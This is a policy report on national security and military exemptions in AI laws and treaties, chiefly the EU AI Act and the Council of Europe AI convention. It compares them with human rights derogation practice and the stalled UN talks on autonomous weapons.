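# National Security Exemptions in AI Agreements: What the Record of Rights Treaties and Arms Control Shows

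## What is a security exemption?

A security exemption is a clause in a law or treaty that frees a state from a rule on grounds of defence, intelligence or national security. Such clauses are common in privacy statutes, trade agreements, weapons treaties and human rights conventions. Most laws and treaties on artificial intelligence now have them too, and exclude military and intelligence uses wholly or in part. Pelc observes in *Making and bending international rules* that all treaties have formal exceptions, because governments need a lawful way to deal with unexpected events. The difficulty, he says, is allowing that flexibility while preventing its abuse.

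Governments have serious reasons for wanting exemptions for security in particular. An agency that must publish its methods shows its targets how to avoid them. An attack can come before a court has time to convene, and a state that accepts strict rules may face rivals that have accepted none. But a drafter can't tell from these reasons how much of a rule to give up. People use the word "exemption" both for a clause that cancels every duty in an agreement and for one that cancels a single duty.

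### Five devices

Viñuales (2016), in *Seven Ways of Escaping a Rule*, identifies seven legal techniques for taking a situation outside a rule. He argues that the choice among them can change who bears the burden of proof, how a court reads the clause and how far it defers to the state. For security exemptions, a shorter list is enough, based on which obligations remain when a state uses each device: scope exclusion, limitation clause, derogation, permitted purpose and withdrawal clause.

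To see the differences, suppose several states sign an agreement on face recognition. Under the agreement, a public body may scan a crowd only if a judge has approved the scan first. The body must log every search, open the log to an independent inspector, and compensate anyone it wrongly detains. If it breaks these rules, it pays a fine. An intelligence agency in one of the states wants to scan 50,000 people at a rally in the capital.

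If the agreement has a *scope exclusion* for national security, it does not cover the agency in the first place. The agency does not have to get a judge's approval, keep a log or admit the inspector, and a man whom officers pull out of the crowd by mistake has no claim under the agreement unless he can argue that the scan was not security work. Other law may still protect him, such as a constitution or a surveillance statute. Bartels and Paddeu (2020), introducing a collection of essays on exceptions in international law, illustrate this form with a rule on killing animals that does not apply to insects. They note that killing a mosquito and killing a person in self-defence can both be lawful, but in different ways. Killing the mosquito needs no justification because the rule does not cover it.

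They also report that scope limits tend to rest on the reasons for the rule itself, while exceptions tend to rest on other reasons. By that standard, security exclusions look misplaced. A person in the crowd has the same interest in not being misidentified whether the police or a spy agency runs the cameras. The difference is the agency's need for secrecy and speed, which is the sort of reason that usually supports an exception, where the state has to make its case.

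A *limitation clause* keeps the rule in force but allows interference that is lawful, necessary and proportionate. The agency may then scan the rally without the judge's prior approval if it can show that a published law allows this and that the threat calls for it. The log, the inspector, the compensation and the fine all remain. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) are expert guidelines on such clauses in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on civil liberties. They allow a state to cite national security only to protect the nation's existence, territory or political independence against force or the threat of force. A plot to storm parliament from the rally could qualify, but local disorder such as a few broken windows would not be enough.

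A *derogation* is a declared, temporary suspension of some treaty rights during a public emergency. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, says in *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) that the emergency must threaten the life of the nation and that the state must have officially proclaimed it. A rally will seldom meet that standard, and the committee thinks the ordinary limits on movement and assembly are generally sufficient even for a mass demonstration with some violence. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) describes a case in which Armenia declared an emergency over post-election protests in Yerevan. Its derogation failed because the government had not shown that the protests threatened the life of the nation.

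A derogation requires a more serious situation than the example has described so far. Suppose soldiers have tried to seize power overnight. The government proclaims an emergency, tells the other parties which duty it is suspending and why, and for thirty days suspends the requirement that a judge approve scans in the capital. The log, the inspector and the fine stay in place unless the emergency strictly requires suspending them too. Compensation is better protected, because the UN Human Rights Committee accepts changes to how remedies work in an emergency but insists that an effective remedy remain. If officers torture a suspect whom the cameras picked out, the derogation gives them no defence, because freedom from torture is a *non-derogable right*, which no emergency allows a state to suspend.

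Weapons treaties often ban a material or activity but allow it for certain uses, called *permitted purposes*. Suppose the agreement bans crowd scanning except to find missing children. The agency may scan the rally for a lost child without proving any emergency. Scanning for anything else stays illegal, and the duties to log, admit the inspector, compensate and pay remain. Compliance is hard to check because permitted and banned scans use the same cameras and software. An outsider watching the square cannot tell them apart, so checking depends almost entirely on whether the log shows which faces the agency searched for.

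The agency cannot use a *withdrawal clause*, because only its government can leave the treaty. If the clause requires six months' notice, every duty stays in force for those six months, and the crowd will have dispersed long before then. After that, every duty ends for all state bodies, including the traffic police as well as the intelligence services. Withdrawal is the least selective device, and also the most visible, because the other parties know the state has left.

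Scholars disagree about what a state is doing when it relies on an exception. Pelc describes the state as legally breaking a rule. *Permission to Act* (2020), an article on trade and investment treaties, argues that exceptions are permissions that limit what the treaty commands. A state that breaks a rule with an excuse would seem to owe an explanation each time, whereas if it has permission, its critics may have to show that it exceeded that permission. Some clauses are also *self-judging*, meaning that the state claims it alone may decide to invoke them.

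### Necessity and proportionality

Measures taken under a limitation clause or a derogation must be both necessary and proportionate. Under the UN Economic and Social Council's Siracusa Principles, a limitation is "necessary" if it is based on a ground the treaty recognises, responds to a pressing public or social need, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. The state may use no more restrictive means than the purpose requires, and it bears the burden of justifying the limitation.

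A measure is necessary only if nothing less intrusive would do the job. If the agency knows that its suspects will arrive through one railway station, cameras there would be enough, so scanning the whole square is unnecessary. A necessary measure can still be disproportionate if the gain isn't worth the intrusion. Suppose the agency has a watch list of ten people and its software wrongly matches one innocent face in a thousand. Among 50,000 people, it will flag about 50 innocent ones and at most ten suspects. Fifty brief identity checks may be justified to stop a bombing, but not to catch ten graffiti artists, even if every other method has failed.

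Derogations face a stricter proportionality test, since the treaties allow only what the emergency "strictly" requires. A derogation is not justified if ordinary limitations would be adequate. The International Law Association's 2025 report on emergencies adds that proportionality also limits where a derogation applies and how long it lasts. In 2015, for example, Ukraine confined its derogation to Crimea and its eastern regions, and extended it to the whole country only after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. After the attempted coup in Türkiye in 2016, the European Court of Human Rights accepted emergency measures for the first months but held that the justification weakened as the danger declined.

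Courts apply these tests with some deference, and so less strictly than the wording suggests. The European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities a wide margin to judge whether an emergency exists and how to meet it, reasoning that they, unlike international judges, are in direct contact with the danger. A state may also act before a disaster occurs. The margin has limits, as the Yerevan case showed.

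### The parts of oversight

Oversight in the invented agreement consisted of a rule, a record, someone allowed to inspect, a remedy for those harmed and a sanction. Human rights law has a counterpart for each. The UN Economic and Social Council's principles call for limits on rights to rest on clear law that everyone can read. A state that derogates must send the other parties its emergency decrees, its reasons and the effects it expects. The legislature must independently review the need for the measures, and the government's own judgment is not conclusive. People who think a measure went too far must have an effective remedy. A state that fails to give notice may lose defences it could otherwise have raised, which is a mild sanction. According to *Emergency and Escape*, by Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, the drafters of these treaties expected notice and monitoring, together with the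 legal restrictions, to limit the suspension of rights.

An exemption can remove one or all of these parts, and the number removed is a poor guide to the damage. If the agency need not keep a log, the inspector may still visit but must rely on the agency's word. If the agency never has to tell people why officers stopped them, victims still have a right to compensation but cannot use it, because they don't know they are victims. By contrast, an agency might be exempt from publishing its log but still show it in secret to a judge with a security clearance. The public then learns less, but *outside review* (examination by a court, inspector or oversight body that does not answer to the agency) remains largely intact.

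*Hollowing out* is the loss of these parts while the agreement stays formally in force. Withdrawal is visible to everyone, but a state can hollow out an agreement and still appear on the list of members. If the exemption is wide enough, it may do so without breaking any clause. Whether an exemption hollows out an agreement also depends partly on other law, because an agency outside a treaty may still face a strict national statute with its own inspector and courts.

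### When use becomes abuse

Using an exemption is not in itself abusing it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, as *Pandemic Pass?* found, the states that formally derogated from human rights treaties were generally not covering for abuse. Use becomes abuse in any of these cases:

- The state uses the exemption outside its stated purpose. (The agency says it is looking for a bomber and searches the crowd for journalists.)
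- The use goes beyond what the threat required. (It keeps all 50,000 faces when it needed ten.)
- The use outlasts the threat. (The bombers are in prison and the cameras still run.)
- The state uses the exemption to conceal wrongdoing. (Officers beat a man in the square, and the agency classifies the footage.)

The first case has the strongest legal basis. Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states to restrict rights for any purpose other than the prescribed one. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026) calls this a ban on the misuse of power. Motives are often mixed, and the agency may want both the bomber and the journalists. In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), the court held that a restriction with mixed purposes can still breach Article 18, depending on which purpose was predominant in light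 of all the circumstances as they develop over time. Strasbourg Observers (2017), a blog on the court's work, called this an entirely new standard. The court also stopped presuming that governments act in good faith and now looks for the hidden purpose objectively, so it can find abuse even if the government doesn't admit it.

Excess is a looser category than misuse of power. At the European Court of Human Rights, a restriction that fails the proportionality test is a violation, but not automatically a misuse of power. An official who honestly overestimates a threat and collects too much data has committed a violation without misusing power. A study of how exemptions work in practice can reasonably count both as abuse, because the people whose data is collected lose the same privacy either way. The remedies may differ, though, because better review can correct an honest mistake, while deliberate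 misuse may also call for punishment.

A long exemption is abusive only if it continues after the threat has ended. The European Court of Human Rights has never expressly required an emergency to be temporary, and it accepted that the one in Northern Ireland lasted for many years. The texts give the least support for treating concealment as abuse. Under the nearest rules, in the UN Economic and Social Council's principles, a state responsible for systematic violations may not cite national security to suppress opposition to them, and states may not limit rights to shield officials from criticism.

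Lawful use that merely looks bad does not count as misuse. Suppose the agency scans the rally for a known bomber and deletes every other face that night. If a newspaper later publishes the story under an alarming headline, the agency may be embarrassed, but it has not misused the exemption. Legality cannot be the only test, however, because under a broad scope exclusion hardly anything the agency does will breach the agreement. In that case, its conduct has to be judged against the purpose the government gave for the exclusion and the threat the government actually faced.

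### What secrecy does to the evidence

Nobody has a full list of the times states have used security exemptions, and the gaps extend beyond spy agencies. The UN Human Rights Committee reported in 2001 that it sometimes learned of a state of emergency only by chance, while reading a state's routine report. The International Law Association examined documents from the UN's periodic human rights reviews of 193 states, up to the summer of 2019. Most mentioned no emergency, but outside sources revealed several that the documents had omitted. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 107 states declared an emergency at home, but only 31 notified an international monitoring body. If states can leave public measures such as curfews and lockdowns out of the international record, the record of classified programmes is likely to be much less complete.

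Secrecy hides restraint as well as abuse. An agency that considered scanning the rally and decided against it leaves nothing for a journalist to find. The cases that become public are therefore not a random sample, and they can mislead. Suppose agencies use an exemption 1,050 times, properly in 1,000 cases and abusively in 50. Suppose also that one abusive use in five comes to light, because victims complain and insiders leak, but only one proper use in a hundred. The public then knows of ten abuses and ten proper uses. Half the known cases are abusive, while the true share is under 5 per cent, so the sample exaggerates the rate of abuse about tenfold. It also misses 40 of the 50 abuses.

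Some countries probably also expose more of their abuses than others. A state with a free press, independent courts and active inspectors will produce more scandals per abuse than one without them, so a simple count can make the better-supervised state look worse. Changes in legal standards also distort the count. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights noted that it had declared few Article 18 complaints admissible and had found violations in even fewer. Findings against Azerbaijan, Russia, Türkiye and others have since multiplied. The increase may partly reflect worse behaviour and partly the court's decision to stop presuming good faith, but the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

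Exposed cases can establish that a kind of abuse happened and show how the exemption made it possible, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens. Inspectors and inquiries that could read all of an agency's files, or a random sample of them, are better sources on frequency because they see the proper uses as well as the abuses.

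## Which AI rules exempt military and intelligence uses?

Most AI rules that governments have written since 2024 exempt military and intelligence uses, usually with a scope exclusion, which removes every duty. Some exclusions cover only systems with no civilian purpose, while others cover anything "related to" security. The two most detailed exclusions are in the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty.

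### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on companies that sell "high-risk" systems and on the bodies that use them. Article 2(3) leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched. It also exempts any AI system that a ministry, private contractor or anyone else sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption extends to foreign systems that are not sold in the EU but whose output an army or intelligence service uses there. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that simplified parts of the Act, did not change the exemption. The exemption's central sentence has the same wording in *Article 2 Scope*, an online edition of the amended text, as it had in 2024.

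The scope of the exemption depends largely on the word "exclusively". Recital 24, an explanatory paragraph in the preamble of the Act as published by the Council of the EU, covers mixed uses. If a company sells a face-matching tool only to an intelligence service, the Act does not apply to the tool. If the company also sells it to the police, it must make the product comply, but the intelligence service's own use remains exempt. If the service lends its copy to the police for a weekend rally, the Act applies to the tool for that weekend, and the police, as the user, must ensure that it complies. If the army buys a commercial tool and adapts it for military work, the Act does not apply to the army's use.

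The exemption therefore depends on how a tool is used. On paper this is a fairly careful design, because a spy tool becomes subject to the civilian rules when it is used for civilian policing. Its weakness is that such a change of use is hard to detect. Article 2 does not require the intelligence service to tell a regulator that it has lent the tool, and a regulator that never had a record of the tool is unlikely to notice.

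The exemption is harder to apply to policing. Under the Act, police need permission from a judge or an independent authority to scan faces in a public place in real time. In an emergency they may start first, but they must request permission within 24 hours and delete the data if it is refused. Preventing a terrorist attack is one of the few permitted purposes. But the EU's Court of Justice also counts terrorism as a threat to national security, and the Act does not cover scanning for national security. Whether police need permission to scan a public square for a suspected bomber therefore depends on how officials classify the operation. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, adds that security agencies increasingly work with police forces, so knowing which agency is involved may not settle whether the Act applies.

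Article 2(3) is not self-judging on its face, because it contains no phrase such as "which the state considers necessary". Vogiatzoglou notes that the European Commission and national authorities must supervise the exemption until someone brings a case to court, and she thinks national approaches could differ significantly.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened for signature the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024), the first binding international treaty on the subject. The treaty requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

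The treaty is not yet in force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government treaty record, lists 20 states and the EU as signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Israel. As of 23 October 2026, only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) states that the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states.

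Article 3 treats national security, national defence and research differently. A party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests, though it may still choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence services. The exemption is given "with the understanding that" such activities respect international law, including human rights law, as well as democratic institutions and processes.

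The explanatory report issued with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) gives more detail, though it is not an authoritative interpretation. Security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of those rights and, where existing treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate. The exemption covers an activity only insofar as it relates to national security, so the treaty still applies to the other uses of a dual-use system (one with both security and civilian uses). It also applies to regular police work, including work on threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake.

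This is not a limitation clause, although it reads like one, because the duties listed in the explanatory report come from older treaties and already bind the states that joined them. A state escapes only what the new treaty would have added, such as the AI-specific duties on transparency, oversight and accountability. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a commentary on an international law blog, calls Article 3(2) a blanket exemption. That is a fair description of its effect on the convention, but a state is still bound by the older treaties it has joined.

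Article 3(4) places national defence outside the treaty, with no option and no "understanding" attached. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, and their report adds only that international law still covers military AI. Neither Article 3(4) nor the report deals with military systems that are passed to another user. If an army lends a drone's cameras to the traffic police, the treaty presumably applies because traffic is not a defence matter, but a reader has to infer this from the general rule on scope.

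The research exclusion in Article 3(3) covers systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty would not apply to a laboratory training a face-matching tool on actors, but it would apply if the laboratory tried the tool on a real crowd. The AI Act similarly exempts research before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. A defence laboratory hardly needs either provision, because the defence exclusion covers the same live test.

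### Rules outside Europe

Exclusions elsewhere tend to be short. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, exempts AI that is used solely for defence or national security and is specified by presidential decree, so the executive decides how far its own exemption extends. In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets rules for how civilian agencies test and supervise AI with serious effects on people. It does not apply to *national security systems*, the legal category for government computer systems used for intelligence, military command or weapons. A separate memorandum, NSPM-11, covers those systems.

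In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, both limited to the non-military domain. Neither body can impose duties, so this limit matters less than an exemption from a binding law. Still, the panel's assessments will leave out armed forces, which are among the more consequential users of AI. The panel could arguably study civilian intelligence agencies, since they are not military in the ordinary sense.

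| Rule | What is outside | Who decides | Duties that remain | Return to scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Seller or user at first, then regulators and courts | Other EU law where it applies, national law and human rights treaties | Yes, even for temporary police or civilian use |
| Convention, Article 3(2): national security | Activities related to protecting national security interests, if the state so chooses | The state, since the treaty creates no court | Existing human rights law and respect for democratic institutions | Yes, for uses unrelated to national security |
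| Convention, Article 3(4): defence | All matters relating to national defence | No procedure | International law in general | No express rule |
| Convention, Article 3(3): research | Systems not yet available for use | No procedure | Human rights law, domestic law and research ethics | Yes, on release or when tests could affect rights |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI solely for defence or security that a decree specifies | The executive, by decree | Other Korean law | No express rule, but "solely" suggests that mixed uses stay in |
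| US memorandum M-25-21 | National security systems | The agency, under a statutory definition | Separate national security rules | Yes, if the system no longer meets the definition |

### How the European exemptions came about

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, exempted only AI for exclusively military purposes. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, added the exemption for national security. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, circulated an early compromise text. ECNL (2022), a European non-profit that works on civil society law, complained that the justification for this text was unclear on basic points, such as whether the exemption covered a system that a company built on its own initiative in the hope of selling it to armies, and whether peacekeeping was a military activity. The final Act resolves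 the first point by exempting systems placed on the market exclusively for military purposes, whoever makes them.

In 2020 the Court of Justice held that the EU's national security exemption covers only what governments do themselves, not measures that work through private companies. Member states then proposed, in a draft regulation on electronic privacy, an exemption that expressly included private actors. Vogiatzoglou traces the AI Act's "type of entity" clause to that proposal and finds the wording almost identical. On her account, governments were trying to regain through legislation the broader exemption they had lost in court.

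The most detailed account of the bargaining comes from leaked minutes. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 internal documents from meetings of member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022 the French representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". The governments of Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden later backed France. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that the member states' common position, settled under Czech chairmanship, addressed national security, defence and military purposes. Final talks with the European Parliament began on 6 December 2023 and lasted a day and a half. An official who was there said the exhausted negotiators reached the Act's prohibitions only at six in the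 morning. A source on the Parliament's side called the fight over the exemption one of the toughest and said the Parliament lost it.

Recital 24 keeps law enforcement and public security in scope, so a police force would have to show that it was really doing national security work to be exempt. Maggiore and colleagues therefore go further than the text when they write that police with national security concerns could now freely aim AI surveillance at climate protests. As described above, though, it is unclear whether anyone would make the police prove that their work qualified. The account lacks explanations from France, Greece, Portugal and Italy, which did not answer the reporters' requests for comment.

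The published drafts of the Council of Europe treaty show how the text changed but not who changed it. In June 2023, Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that the draft already excluded national defence and that countries were discussing a broader exemption for national security. Yet the scope article in the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) has no security exclusion. The draft instead had something much closer to a limitation clause, which allowed exceptions to its principles, for national security and defence among other grounds, only where a state's domestic law and international obligations already permitted them. The committee's chair had drafted this wording with the secretariat, and the delegations had not yet discussed it.

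The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December 2023 no longer contained the chair's clause. It had a separate defence exclusion and four competing options for national security. One was self-judging and preserved a state's ability to take the measures "that it determines are necessary". Another let a state restrict parts of the treaty where necessary to protect "essential" national security interests. The other two, which were very similar, did not require a state to apply the treaty to AI that protected essential security interests, if the state acted consistently with international law.

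The final clause is closest to this last pair, but looser. It drops the word "essential" and exempts activities "related to the protection of" security interests, rather than AI used "to protect" them. The most important change is probably from "if" to "with the understanding that". Under the December wording, a state that used AI in breach of human rights law would arguably have lost the exemption and come back under the treaty. Under the final wording, that state would still have broken human rights law but would probably keep the exemption. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of national legislators, proposed limiting states' ability to restrict the treaty on security grounds, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reported. The adopted text kept the broad version.

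Nobody outside the talks can say which governments requested those changes. Stoyanova asked the secretariat for the negotiating papers and learned that states' positions are not public, which is normal for Council of Europe treaties. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which relied on interviews, found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations. That makes them the most likely to have written any major compromise, though it does not prove that either wrote this one.

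### Governments' reasons and the critics' replies

The EU's first reason for the exemption is that its founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 cites the relevant treaty article, and a law that ignored that article would invite a court challenge. The critics accept the article but dispute how far it reaches. Vogiatzoglou argues that an exemption that includes private companies contradicts the Court of Justice's reading of the treaty, and that the court could one day narrow the exemption.

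The Council of Europe can make a similar argument about defence, which its statute puts outside its remit, but not about national security. Its best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, treats national security as a possible ground for restricting rights. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, a position paper by the body that represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, therefore asked the drafters either to leave national security out of the text or to list it as a ground for restrictions that are lawful, necessary and proportionate. CINGO was also worried that countries outside Europe, such as the United States and Japan, could join the AI treaty without being bound by the European Convention. The concern is real but somewhat overstated, because both countries belong to the UN's civil liberties covenant,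 which has similar tests, although no international court enforces it.

The second reason is secrecy and operational need. Recital 24 refers to the "specific nature and operational needs" of national security work. The risks of tipping off targets and acting too late are good reasons to exempt an intelligence service from listing its tools in a public register, and perhaps from prior approval, but weaker reasons to exempt it from keeping records or testing for accuracy, which it can do in secret. The AI Act's treatment of the police suggests that a narrower exemption was possible. Police work can also be sensitive and urgent, but the Act still covers the police and gives them specific exceptions, such as the 24-hour rule.

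Recital 24 also presents public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in military operations. The laws of war bind armies whatever software they use, but many governments doubt that these laws are enough. Jurist reported that at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026, most participating governments maintained that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

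The last reason is that there might be no treaty without an exemption. Hoxtell reports that the Commission and many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, put wide membership ahead of an ambitious text. He thinks the exemptions will probably make the treaty less effective, but that the compromises also made it more adaptable and open to more countries. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* (2024), written just after the talks, describes this trade-off as common in human rights treaties, where stricter terms tend to mean fewer ratifications.

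It is doubtful that the treaty needed the security exemption to win agreement. In the best-documented threat not to sign, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom objected in January 2024 to covering private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a law firm's report. Some of them may have held equally firm views on security, but this can't be confirmed because the negotiating record is closed. All five have signed, but the compromise has not yet led any of them to ratify the treaty, and the Global Governance Institute found it hard to imagine the US Senate approving any major human rights treaty.

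EU governments had another reason to accept a loose text. Hoxtell found that their negotiators expected the AI Act to bind them anyway, so a weak treaty would not lower standards at home. That reasoning is sound for most uses of AI, but not for intelligence and defence, which the AI Act also exempts.

Critics and defenders also disagree about how much the exemptions matter in practice. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer whom Maggiore and colleagues interviewed, expects little effect, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights and an exemption from one law does not make a practice legal. Vogiatzoglou gives a commercial reason to expect little effect. Security agencies often depend on companies to build their AI, and a company that also sells to the police must make its product comply with the Act, so a separate version for security agencies may not be worth the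 cost. She adds that EU data protection law can still apply where an agency's data came from private firms.

Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches in Brussels on the legal and ethical issues of AI, is less reassured. She told the same reporters that oversight mostly starts after a violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain. Her objection is the stronger one when surveillance is secret, since people can't complain about a scan they never learn of. A compliant product also helps only up to a point. A well-tested face-matching tool will misidentify fewer people, but an agency can still use it on a crowd it shouldn't be scanning.

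### Could a separate military agreement fill the gap?

If international law is the right place for military AI, states could write a separate agreement for it. So far they have produced only non-binding political declarations. The United States launched one in 2023, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It calls for legal reviews, testing and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. About 60 states supported the "blueprint for action" from a 2024 summit in Seoul, but China did not. When governments met again in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 present endorsed the result, and the United States and China did not. These texts contain sensible rules, but none provides for inspectors, remedies or sanctions.

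The main attempt at something firmer concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. It is taking place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts especially harmful arms. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and governments then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 governments asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), which left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting at the United Nations.

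A review conference in November 2026 had to decide on the next step. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding deal that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate for treaty negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law was sufficient, and had earlier said that the talks must weigh humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

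On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two more years, to the end of 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and postponed choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that it could be viewed positively or negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, defended the outcome as a significant step forward because the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate unattainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

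"Elaborate" is a stronger verb than "consider and formulate", and a text that the major military powers help to write is more likely to bind them than one they reject. But the outcome weakens the claim that another forum is better suited to regulating exempt military AI. The EU can say in its defence that three of the seven countries behind the proposal are EU members. The United States is in a weaker position because it has signed a treaty that excludes defence and has resisted binding rules in the forum that deals with defence.

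Even a binding protocol on autonomous weapons would cover only part of what the AI laws leave out, because much military and intelligence AI is not a weapon. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* cites an analyst who noted that the Council of Europe treaty would not affect Israel's use of AI to select and attack targets in Gaza. The protocol might also not cover a system that only recommends targets and leaves the decision to attack to an officer. It certainly would not cover an intelligence agency's scanning of faces at a rally, and no government has proposed a treaty on that use.

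## What happened when governments suspended rights in emergencies?

Most AI exemptions take effect without a declaration, an end date or notice to anyone. Derogation from a human rights treaty is stricter. States have used it since the 1950s, and courts and expert bodies have reviewed many of the results, so there is a long record of how governments behave when an exemption comes with conditions.

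### The procedure

The main emergency clauses are in the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the European Convention on Human Rights and the American Convention on Human Rights, which applies mostly in Latin America. The United Kingdom proposed the UN clause in the late 1940s. Hafner-Burton and colleagues report that the British argued that war already released states from most treaty duties, so a clause with conditions would bind them more tightly than no clause would. Comstock (2026), in *Human rights treaty derogation and COVID-19*, recounts that the United States and the Netherlands preferred general limitation clauses, while France wanted to cover crises short of war. The 1952 compromise covered peacetime crises too, but required states that suspended rights to give their reasons, because governments had often abused emergency powers.

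| | UN covenant, Article 4 | European Convention, Article 15 | American Convention, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Public emergency that threatens the life of the nation | War or other public emergency that threatens the life of the nation | War, public danger or other emergency that threatens the state's independence or security |
| Official proclamation | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
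| Permitted measures | Only what the situation strictly requires | The same | The same, and only for as long as it requires |
| Rights that no emergency can suspend | Life, freedom from torture and slavery, freedom of thought and religion, and a few others | A shorter list: life (except in lawful acts of war), freedom from torture and slavery, no retroactive punishment | The longest list, which adds family rights, nationality, political participation and the court guarantees that protect the listed rights |
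| Notice goes to | The other parties, through the UN Secretary-General | The Council of Europe's Secretary General | The other parties, through the Organization of American States |

The American Convention's threshold looks lower than the others, but the International Law Association reports that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has compensated with strict proportionality requirements. The difference over proclamation has had some effect. In *Brannigan and McBride v. United Kingdom* (1993), two men whom police had detained in Northern Ireland argued that the British derogation was invalid because the government had not officially proclaimed an emergency. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the claim (Helfer 2021, *Rethinking Derogations from Human Rights Treaties*).

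None of the three lists of protected rights includes privacy or personal liberty, so a government may suspend the usual limits on surveillance and detention. It therefore matters who can review a detention. In 1987 the Inter-American court advised that habeas corpus, a detainee's right to have a judge rule on the detention, must remain available in every emergency. The European court has been less demanding, at times accepting remedies outside the courts.

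In *Zambrano Vélez v. Ecuador* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights treated Ecuador's failure to give notice of its derogation as a separate violation. Other states can challenge a derogation, but Hafner-Burton and colleagues found that they have rarely done so, and only in Europe.

### Which governments derogate

Hafner-Burton and colleagues compared derogations under all three treaties with a list of declared and undeclared emergencies, which they drew mainly from the US State Department's annual human rights reports. Counting each country once a year from 1977 to 2007, they found 1,193 cases in which a treaty party had an emergency. The party derogated in only about a fifth of these cases. Just 33 states appear in their table of derogations, and Peru filed 264 of the 586 notices. Peru's constitution limits an emergency to 60 days at a time, and each renewal produced another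 notice.

Among states with emergencies, stable democracies had about twice the odds of derogating that other states had, and so did states with a court that could rule on the executive's actions. Hafner-Burton and colleagues attribute this to domestic politics. Suppose a government announces that it is suspending freedom of assembly in one region for twelve months because of violent protests. Voters and judges are more likely to tolerate this for a while, and they can later check whether the government kept to those limits. An autocrat whom nobody can vote out or overrule gains little from such an announcement. Stable democracies were also more likely to state which rights they had suspended and for how long, which fits this account.

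Five stable democracies with strong courts (Colombia, Israel, Türkiye, Venezuela and the United Kingdom) derogated for five or more years in a row. All five faced severe political violence, and some narrowed their derogations over time, but Hafner-Burton and colleagues concede that their theory does not fully explain these cases.

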